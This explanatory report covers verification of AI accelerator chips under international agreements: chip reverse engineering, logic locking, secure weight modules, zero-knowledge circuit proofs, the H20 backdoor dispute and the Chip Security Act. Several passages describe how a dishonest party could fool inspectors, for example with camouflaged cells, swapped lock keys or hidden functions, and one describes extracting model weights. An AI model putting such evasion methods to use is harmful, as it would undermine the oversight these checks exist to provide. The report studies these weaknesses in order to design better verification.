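A camouflaged cell looks the same under a microscope whether it computes, say, NAND or NOR. If a circuit has 20 camouflaged cells with two possible functions each, the images are consistent with 2²⁰ circuits, or about a million. A dishonest prover could declare the most harmless one. Camouflage also goes against the advice of Dorschel and colleagues, who found that some ordinary cells already look alike by accident and recommended avoiding look-alike cells. An agreement might allow camouflage in some parts of a chip and forbid it in the security module.

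Logic locking adds gates that depend on a secret key, which the designer loads after manufacture. Here is the half adder with a one-bit lock, *k*:

```
XOR   g1    in: n1, n2    out: n3
XOR   g2    in: n3, k     out: sum
AND   g3    in: n1, n2    out: carry
```

The circuit adds correctly when *k* is 0, but when *k* is 1, *sum* flips and 1 + 1 comes out as 3. A real lock has many key bits, so a factory that knows every gate but not the key still can't sell working copies.

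Like the factory, a verifier with a perfect netlist still lacks the key. The prover could also show inspectors one key and load another later. Sometimes the verifier can do without the key by treating it as another input and proving that a rule holds for every key, such as that *start* is never 1 when *signature_ok* is 0. If the rule holds for only some keys, the verifier has to know which one the chip uses.

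A shield is a mesh of fine wires above the circuit. If someone cuts it while the chip is powered, a sensor can detect the break and trigger the erasure of secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests studying several such measures for AI hardware, including memory that wipes itself and enclosures around whole servers or racks. Adapting them could take substantial work, according to the paper.

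Verifiers want tamper protection too, because it makes a chip harder for the prover to modify after an inspection. But opening a protected chip may erase the firmware that inspectors came to examine. Erasure also removes only stored data, not wiring, so it doesn't protect the accelerator's design or a hardwired model from delayering.

Naskar (2026) recovered all the weights of three small networks from an unprotected NVIDIA device, using only administrator access. *TESSERA*, the paper reporting this attack, proposes a defense for small devices whose AI processor shares its memory with the main processor. The weights stay encrypted in the shared memory outside the chip, and a circuit on the chip decrypts each piece just before use.

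Naskar projects that the scheme would reduce memory speed by 1.6%, but this estimate comes from models and measurements on other hardware because nobody has made the chip yet. Naskar also assumes that attackers do not open the die, where fuses hold the device's private key. An inspector who reads the memory of a running chip would see only encrypted data, and would need the key or a trustworthy report from the chip to learn which model it was running.

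### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society on priorities for AI security. One of the top ten was a secure weight module, a proposed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Users could send it inputs and receive outputs, but not run their own programs on it.

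Existing confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers. It would hold its weights in a write-once store, and fixed pathways would keep them away from the memory for inputs and outputs.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that such modules could support international verification, because the hardware would restrict how anyone could use the weights. For this to work, a rival government has to believe that the module does what its maker claims, and the protections against thieves make that difficult. The module should erase its secrets when someone opens it and resist attacks that analyse its power use or electromagnetic emissions. That resistance might also block Baker and colleagues' proposal to measure a chip's clock speed from its emissions. Any hidden function inside the module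 would be as well protected as the weights.

Inspectors could avoid part of this conflict by opening modules before anyone loads weights into them. The prover would buy more modules than it needs, the verifier would choose some at random to take apart, and the rest would go into service. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure hardware more generally, recommends combining destructive inspection with this kind of random choice, which cryptographers call cut-and-choose. Both sides still have to trust that nobody swaps or alters the remaining modules.

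A chip with a hardwired model has its weights from the start, so there is no empty version to inspect. However, Taalas changes only two metal layers between models. A verifier could perhaps examine a chip with a public model to learn about all the layers it shares with a chip with a secret model. The other two layers would still need a different check.

The secure weight module would also be large. Gekker and colleagues describe it as effectively a full GPU in a tamper-resistant enclosure. They expect its limited set of operations to make formal verification more practical than on an ordinary GPU, but an inspector would still have to recover a very large netlist. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against the most capable governments will take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

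Somebody also has to hold the keys that identify genuine modules. In current systems this is usually the hardware vendor, which could vouch for a false module. Gekker and colleagues say that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement. They regard imitation as an open problem, because even a perfect module would not stop people from training another model on its answers.

### Showing inspectors less

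A prover could limit what inspectors see by letting them image only a security module with an open-source design. The inspectors would learn little from it because the design is already public. The prover still has to trust the laboratory not to image the rest of the die, and the verifier has to trust that the module isn't a decoy.

Inspectors could also check secret data without seeing it, by using a sealed computer that compares the images with the layout and displays only "match" or "no match". Baker and colleagues suggest a similar method for checking AI workloads, with results limited to a few bits.

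An automated check that gives only a yes or no would not work well with current imaging methods. Puschner and colleagues had false alarms on all four chips they tested, so a computer that required a perfect match would have rejected every one. Someone has to look at the doubtful spots, perhaps analysts from both countries who see only small image patches and don't know where on the chip each patch belongs.

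The parties also have to agree on the questions beforehand. Otherwise, an inspector could find a secret number between 1 and 65,536 with only 16 yes-or-no questions, by halving the range each time.

### Lessons from warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on the problem of inspections exposing secrets. Baker points out that states have accepted some loss of secrecy for arms control, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A warhead's design is much more sensitive. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain that treaties have focused on missiles and bombers partly because inspecting warheads could reveal how they work.

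An information barrier is meant to keep a warhead inspection from exposing secrets. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), it shields the raw measurements and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. But both sides have to trust the barrier. The warhead's owner worries that it leaks the measurements, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch makes a fake warhead pass.

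Britain and Norway tried to build trust by designing the barrier together. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that they tested two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state. Goodwill can break down even between allies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confusion and friction soon developed between the two teams in a similar exercise that the United States and Britain sponsored in 2010 and 2011.

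Kütt and Glaser write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted barrier. They built one around the 6502, an old processor with only about 4,200 transistors. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 80 million times as many. The 6502's designers did not know that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they are unlikely to have hidden anything in it to compromise an inspection.

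Kowitt and colleagues' barrier has no digital processors, only about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and individual transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so the circuit can select energies by counting only those that arrive within two agreed periods. It displays the counts on a row of lights. The potentially sensitive raw signal reaches only 15 of the parts.

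The counts could still reveal something about the warhead, so its owner places a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam. Inspectors compare the counts with those from a trusted reference object behind the same foil. In the demonstration, the system matched samples of highly enriched uranium and distinguished them from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues do not say how to establish where the parts came from, and leave the detector, cables and neutron source to future work.

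They also argue that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic in a digital chip with millions of transistors at the 50 nm scale. That may be too pessimistic for a chip that inspectors can destroy and compare with its layout, since Puschner and colleagues found every planted change at 65 and 40 nm. But the concern is fair for the chip inside the barrier, which inspectors cannot destroy because it has to keep working.

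A circuit of 500 parts is enough to count neutrons, but comparing terabytes of chip images takes modern computers, whose chips may also need inspection. Baker and colleagues accept that technology for confidential disclosure is secure only if the verifier has other reasons to trust the hardware it runs on. They suggest that the verifier could run its own computations on devices from several suppliers and compare the results, which would expose a backdoor in one supplier's devices unless the suppliers had coordinated.

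Using several suppliers increases the prover's risk, because a single leaking machine is enough to expose the design. The prover would probably insist on a joint laboratory with no outside connections. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure, and the same arrangement might suit a laboratory with microscopes. Each side would then have to rely on its own guards to spot anything the other side brought in or took out.

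*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a more ambitious approach, in which the instruments compare two objects without measuring the sensitive information, so there is nothing to protect afterwards. It is hard to see how an electron microscope could do this, because it has to record an image before anyone can compare it with the layout.

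### Proofs about a secret circuit

A design file is easier to keep secret than a chip under a microscope, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about the design is true without revealing the design itself. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, use one to show that a secret circuit does the same thing as a public specification.

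The prover first commits to the circuit, which fixes it without revealing it. Suppose part of the circuit's description is the number 3, and the verifier has two secret numbers, 7 and 20. A cryptographic exchange gives the prover

20 + 3 × 7 = 41

but neither 7 nor 20. The verifier does not see 3 or 41. If the prover later wanted to pretend that the number had been 4, it would have to produce 48, which it cannot work out without knowing the 7. The real protocol uses numbers with 2¹²⁸ possible values, so guessing is hopeless.

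The prover then connects the secret circuit and the specification to the same inputs and adds gates that output 1 if the two results differ. The prover assumes that this output is 1 and derives a contradiction, which proves that the circuits are equivalent. The verifier checks every step of the derivation using the commitments, without seeing the secret circuit.

A prover could try to cheat by hiding a contradiction in the description of the secret circuit, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Shen and colleagues therefore also make the prover show that the secret part is consistent on its own and shares only inputs and outputs with the public part.

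The method is still slow. One small component of the AES encryption standard took 83 minutes, or 29 with an optimisation that reveals a little more about the structure of the proof. Multipliers become difficult very quickly:

| Size of the two numbers multiplied | Steps in the proof | Time without the optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 199 | 1.2 seconds |
| 3 bits | 1,970 | 5 seconds |
| 4 bits | 16,250 | 53 seconds |
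| 5 bits | 100,619 | 7 minutes |
| 6 bits | 667,234 | 69 minutes |

Adding the last bit to the multiplier's width made the proof 6.6 times as long. If each further bit did the same, an 8-bit multiplier like those in Google's first TPU would need about 29 million steps, but the current software can handle only about 8.4 million. The protocol also covers only circuits without storage.

The scheme by Shen and colleagues reveals the size of the proof and roughly how many gates the circuit has. They consider this acceptable for a company selling a circuit design, which may even want to advertise a low gate count. The scheme needs a public specification, which exists for AES but not for most of an accelerator. They say the general approach could also prove individual properties, so a prover might show that *start* always requires a valid signature without publishing the rest of the design.

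The verifier has to trust the cryptography and the software that runs it, but not the prover's claims about the circuit. However, the proof covers only the design that the prover committed to, and the factory may have built something else. To check that the chip matches, a person or a sealed computer would still have to compare images of it with the secret design.

### Whether to publish the methods

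Hardware reverse engineering can help inspectors, but Karadağ and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also use it to extract design secrets and prepare attacks on hardware. They argue that public research is still necessary because without it, defenders can't judge what attackers can do or whether a protection works.

Researchers have repeatedly broken or bypassed the encryption that protects FPGA bitstreams, so designers now know not to rely on it completely. Zonenberg and colleagues gave a similar warning about antifuses, and Dorschel and colleagues published a weakness together with an inexpensive way to avoid it. Karadağ and colleagues add that legal restrictions often bind only researchers who obey the law.

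The main argument for caution is that a free tool makes secrets easier for everyone to extract, including thieves who could not have developed the tool themselves. Language-model tools such as LOCA could make extraction easier still. Software companies can often respond to a published attack with an update, but a chip maker cannot change the circuits it has already sold.

Many organisations already keep their work private. In Karadağ and colleagues' survey, 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations came with public tools or data, compared with 19% of the rest.

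How much a publication helps thieves depends on what else they need. Copying an accelerator also takes expensive laboratory equipment and people who can use it, so free image-recognition software removes only part of the cost. If the target is an FPGA with a readable bitstream, free software may remove most of the cost. Published images of a commercial chip expose that chip immediately, while a general method may expose nothing until somebody applies it.

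Karadağ and colleagues therefore propose that researchers image chips with open-source designs, made with open-source manufacturing kits, and publish the images with the correct answers. Others could then test their methods on these images without exposing any company's secrets. Karadağ and colleagues concede that such test sets would not capture every difficulty of the latest commercial chips.

They want governments to leave room in export controls for public research and teaching, not to abandon the controls altogether. Otherwise, they warn, the skills will remain with a few organisations that have security clearance. Even a government agency that hires one of them often can't check the results, because the contractor keeps its tools and data to itself.

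## Who could carry out the check, and who would believe it

Karadağ and colleagues write that a government agency that can't check the findings of a contractor it has hired ultimately has to take them on trust. A rival government lacks that trust and has even less reason to accept the findings, so a verifier has to choose its laboratory as carefully as its microscopes.

The laboratory needs equipment that can handle the chip, legal permission to open it and share the findings, and preferably the design files to compare it with. The other side also has to believe the result. No existing type of organisation does well on all four.

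| Candidate | Equipment | Design files | Legal position | Credibility to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or factory | Very good | Has its own | Free to examine its own chips | Very low |
| Commercial analysis firm | Very good | Usually none | Contracts limit what it can share | Depends on its home country and clients |
| State or defence laboratory | Possibly the best, but largely secret | Some, from domestic firms | Secrecy rules limit what it can share | Low abroad |
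| University | Good for older chips | Only from partners | Often uncertain | Fairly good if others can repeat the work |
| Joint or third-party body | None yet | Whatever an agreement provides | Whatever an agreement provides | Potentially the best |

### The laboratories that exist today

Designers know their chips best, but they have an interest in the result. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that it found all 21 vulnerabilities in one group of hardware flaws internally in 2024. Academics told them that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. At the time, NVIDIA did not pay outsiders who reported flaws. A designer that reports no flaws may therefore have missed some or chosen not to disclose them.

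An official certificate may not help much either. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. The US Department of Defense buys chips from factories it has vetted through its Trusted Foundry Program, but its approval of a factory is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

The commercial firm TechInsights has shown publicly that it can open current accelerators and identify who made the dies. It sells its reports, so most people learn of its findings second-hand. In October 2025 China put the company on its list of "unreliable entities", which restricts Chinese organisations' dealings with it. TechInsights may well have been right about Huawei's chips, but it could not now act as a neutral inspector under an agreement with China.

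State laboratories publish some of their work, such as the X-ray instrument at NIST, and keep some secret. The secrecy matters less if a government only wants to inform itself, but if it wants to accuse another country of cheating, it has to reveal enough of its methods for others to judge the accusation.

Universities can be much more open. Puschner and colleagues released the images and design files from their search for planted changes, so anyone can repeat it. To do the same with an NVIDIA GPU, a university would need equipment for a much newer technology node and help from NVIDIA, because its own researchers didn't design the chip.

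Governments could test any of these laboratories by having each side alter some design files and asking the laboratory to find the changes without knowing where they were. A good score would show that the laboratory was competent but not that it was honest, because the staff could find every planted change and still keep quiet about a real one later. To check the laboratory's honesty, the verifier needs a second laboratory that the first cannot influence.

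### Repeating published results

A second laboratory can repeat the work only if the first shares its data and software. Karadağ and colleagues tested how often published research can be repeated. Over more than six months, two research assistants tried to obtain and run all the tools, images and other data that the surveyed papers had made public.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers in the survey | 187 |
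| Papers that reported public tools or data | 31 |
| Distinct sets of tools or data (two papers shared one) | 30 |
| Sets still at least partly available | 25 |
| Papers with working tools and results that the team could test | 18 |
| Papers whose key results the team reproduced | 7 |

All 20 available tools ran, but only six ran without problems. The assistants spent at least six hours, and often much longer, on each set before giving up. Some repairs were small, such as installing a missing package or correcting a file path.

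Most of the 11 failures came from missing materials, such as chip images, netlists, labelled data or scoring software. The failures do not show that the original results were wrong. The team did not contact the original researchers, some of whom might still have had the missing files. But a verifier in an international dispute can't count on such help, particularly if the researchers work for the other side.

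The team reproduced two of nine papers on getting from a chip to a netlist, compared with five of nine on FPGAs and netlist analysis. The reproduced papers include the analysis of the iPhone chip by Klix and colleagues, although Klix also co-wrote the survey. The team failed to reproduce GNN-RE, the neural network that labels gates, and DANA, the program that finds registers.

Researchers published tools or data with 24% of the papers from 2021 to 2025, up from 9% of earlier ones. But three of the sets kept on ordinary websites or code-sharing platforms have already disappeared. Inspectors would have to preserve their files more reliably, because the check destroys the chip and the files would be the only record of what it looked like. They could give both governments a sealed copy of every image and of the exact software version before anyone announced a result.

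### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA had adapted for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a US congressman who designed chips when he was a physicist, was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

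NVIDIA's denial could still be true. An ordinary GPU has a unique identity key and a network connection, and software can use both to estimate the chip's location. One person might call this a backdoor and another a normal use of documented features. The two sides would have to agree on a definition before any laboratory could settle the matter.

It is unclear whether either side has published circuit-level evidence. China would have the easier task, because its laboratories can obtain H20s without asking NVIDIA and a single hidden circuit would prove the accusation. Photographs alone would not convince sceptics abroad, because China could have faked them or altered the chip. But if China published the circuit's exact position on the die and the wires involved, anyone with another H20 and a suitable laboratory could look in the same place.

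NVIDIA has to prove a negative, so it would have to account for every gate in the package and for the firmware. Even that would not show what firmware NVIDIA might sign later. It could invite inspectors to compare the chip with its design files, but those files are among the company's most valuable secrets, and the US government might not let it share them with China.

### The Chip Security Act

While NVIDIA was denying that its chips could be controlled remotely, Congress was working on a bill that would require a way to track them. Foster is one of the sponsors of that bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier,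 when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

A June 2026 version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

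The bill does not require a new circuit. The committee's definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a customer could prepare for them. A secret buyer could return the missing chips for the day of the inspection.

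Industry statements conflict on whether tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could of course do it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already exist on H100s.

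The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. One of the other two bills would stop NVIDIA from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

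NVIDIA is taking a similar step without waiting for the law. Faisal reports that NVIDIA will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

The H20 dispute may therefore return in another form with other countries. A customer in Southeast Asia who buys an accelerator with a tracking mechanism will know the mechanism exists, but may want proof that it reports only the chip's location and cannot switch the chip off. If the mechanism is software, a netlist won't provide that proof, because the circuit is the same with and without it. If it is hardware, an analyst could trace its wires to determine which other parts of the chip it can affect. The buyer would probably do better to ask for the design of that one module than to delayer the whole GPU.

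### What the law allows

The law is fairly permissive for a laboratory that wants to open and examine an H20. Chip layouts have their own legal protection, separate from patents. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 bars people from copying a layout without permission, but section 906 lets them reproduce it to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas and circuitry in it. They may also use what they learn in an original layout of their own. Article 5 of the European Community's 1987 directive on chip layouts contains similar exceptions.

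These exceptions seem to cover an analyst who photographs each layer to find out how the circuit works. It is less clear whether they cover someone who puts the full set of images online, where others could use them for a different purpose. A paper that shows a few cells at high magnification carries less risk, but it doesn't let anyone else repeat the analysis.

US and EU trade secret law also generally allows reverse engineering. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not count it as an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's trade secrets directive of the same year lets people take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they are under a legal duty not to acquire the secret.

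Official inspectors can learn more about an accelerator than someone who buys one on the open market, but they are less free to share what they find. The buyer can examine the accelerator quite freely. An inspector who also receives its layout file will normally have signed a confidentiality agreement first, and may then need permission to share each image.

Contracts can restrict the buyer as well. Karadağ and colleagues list licence terms and non-disclosure agreements among the obstacles to sharing data. The terms may apply to the design software, the cell library or the chip itself. A university that commissioned a test chip could own the chip and the RTL but still be unable to publish the layout, because the layout contains the foundry's cells.

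Export controls apply even if the owner of the secrets agrees. According to Karadağ and colleagues, open-source tools for reverse engineering chips could count as dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, under EU rules and need explicit export approval. US rules generally exempt published information, but giving controlled, unpublished technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside an American laboratory.

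Export law and the confidentiality agreement together work badly for an arms-control inspector. Posting images publicly may be easier under export law than showing them to one Chinese colleague in a locked room, but the confidentiality agreement allows only the private showing. An international agreement on AI chips would therefore need its own legal permissions, which each country would have to write into domestic law. These permissions would have to cover the transport of samples to the laboratory, the images, the software, and what inspectors may say in public if they find something.

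Governments can make exceptions. Karadağ and colleagues give the example of Ghidra, a free tool for reverse engineering software that the US government backs despite its potential for misuse. They suggest that universities should help researchers with legal advice and export applications, and that chip companies should offer licences that allow research on less sensitive designs.

### Two governments or a third party

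In the simplest arrangement, two governments would each examine a sample of the other's chips in their own laboratories. Each could trust its own staff and would not have to explain its methods. But each would also obtain its rival's designs, and other countries could not tell whether an accusation was true. If Washington accused Beijing of altering a chip and Beijing denied it, they would not know whom to believe, much as in the H20 dispute.

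Baker and colleagues expect that smaller countries might rely on the large ones to monitor each other. In an agreement that included the United States and China, a third country with a limited intelligence service could assume that the two would watch each other, because each has an interest in catching the other cheating. This would not work if both broke the rules and preferred to say nothing.

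A third-party body could examine both sides' chips by the same procedure and report to every member. A country with no chip industry would be a natural host, since it would gain little by stealing a design. Finding staff would be difficult because few people have experience with advanced chips, and many of them have worked for the companies or governments whose chips they would inspect.

Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspected nuclear facilities for decades, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. They do not recommend giving an international body its own spies, because that would create new risks for its members. A chip inspectorate would probably also need tips from governments, and would then have to decide which were genuine and which were meant to get a rival's newest accelerator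 taken apart.

Governments can also combine bilateral and third-party checks. Anti-doping agencies keep part of an athlete's sample so that the athlete can ask for a second test. Inspectors could similarly draw several chips from the same production lot and seal them while both governments watch. The third party would examine one chip, and each government could examine one of the others. If all three laboratories found the same extra circuit in the same place, the accused government would have difficulty blaming dust or an examiner's bad faith.

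If only one laboratory found an alteration, the result would be harder to interpret. The factory might have altered only some of the chips, or one of the laboratories might have made a mistake or lied. The other laboratories could check whether the sealed image files supported the claim, but they could not tell from the images whether somebody had swapped the chip before it reached the microscope.

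### Chip inspection among other checks

Even if everyone believed the result, it would apply only to the circuit, not to what the owner did with it. For that reason, Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification include chip inspection as one of several ways to make the equipment in the technical layers trustworthy, not as a layer of its own.

| Layer | What the verifier could learn | Main weakness |
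|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | The chips come from a supply chain the verifier may not trust |
| Network taps | What data passed between the chips | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware, and encryption can hide the data |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Roughly how much computing took place | Small undeclared jobs may go unnoticed |
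| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | A cheater can use a small and loyal team |
| Interviews with employees | Whether their accounts agree | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages reveal | Others find it hard to check |

The first layer would offer the most detail and depends most on the AI chip's own circuit. If an inspection revealed a serious flaw in the circuit, the owner might have to replace every chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government that had based its whole agreement on these chips would be under great pressure to overlook the flaw.

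Network taps and sensors move the check to separate devices, which engineers can design for security and add to existing data centres. Both sides have to trust these devices, as with the information barriers for warheads. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design, scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

Hardware reverse engineering may be much better suited to checking such devices than to checking the accelerators themselves. A device that measures power does not need an advanced chip, so it could use a small one with a published layout, made at one of the older nodes where Puschner and colleagues found every planted change. The samples would also be cheap to destroy. A tap on a fast link between accelerators would be harder to inspect because it needs more capable hardware.

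Inspecting an accelerator can help the other layers in a more limited way, for instance by supplying the count of arithmetic units that a verifier needs to interpret the sensor readings. The other layers can also catch what an inspector misses. If a designer hid extra multipliers and the analysts overlooked them, a secret training run on those multipliers would still use electricity, send data between chips and require people to set it up.

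An inspector who examines chips from declared data centres learns nothing about violations at undeclared ones. To find those sites, a verifier would have to track chips from the factory onwards or rely on intelligence and informants.

Adding layers helps most if they do not fail together. Suppose each of three technical layers has a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

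1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared flaw, such as a backdoor in the computers that analyse all the data, disables all three layers. The chance of success falls to 70% (0.8 × 87.5%). A fourth technical layer with the same flaw would raise it only to 75%. A whistleblower programme that does not depend on those computers and has a 50% chance of success would raise it to 85% instead.

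These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers have made substantial progress. They propose that developers build pilot versions before mass production and let the best attackers try to break them, perhaps in an international competition or with help from intelligence agencies.

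The layers that rely on people could start sooner, because they need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the staff who maintain the data centres.

But Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering. A company that needs fewer engineers has fewer potential whistleblowers, so a verifier would have to rely more on the hardware.
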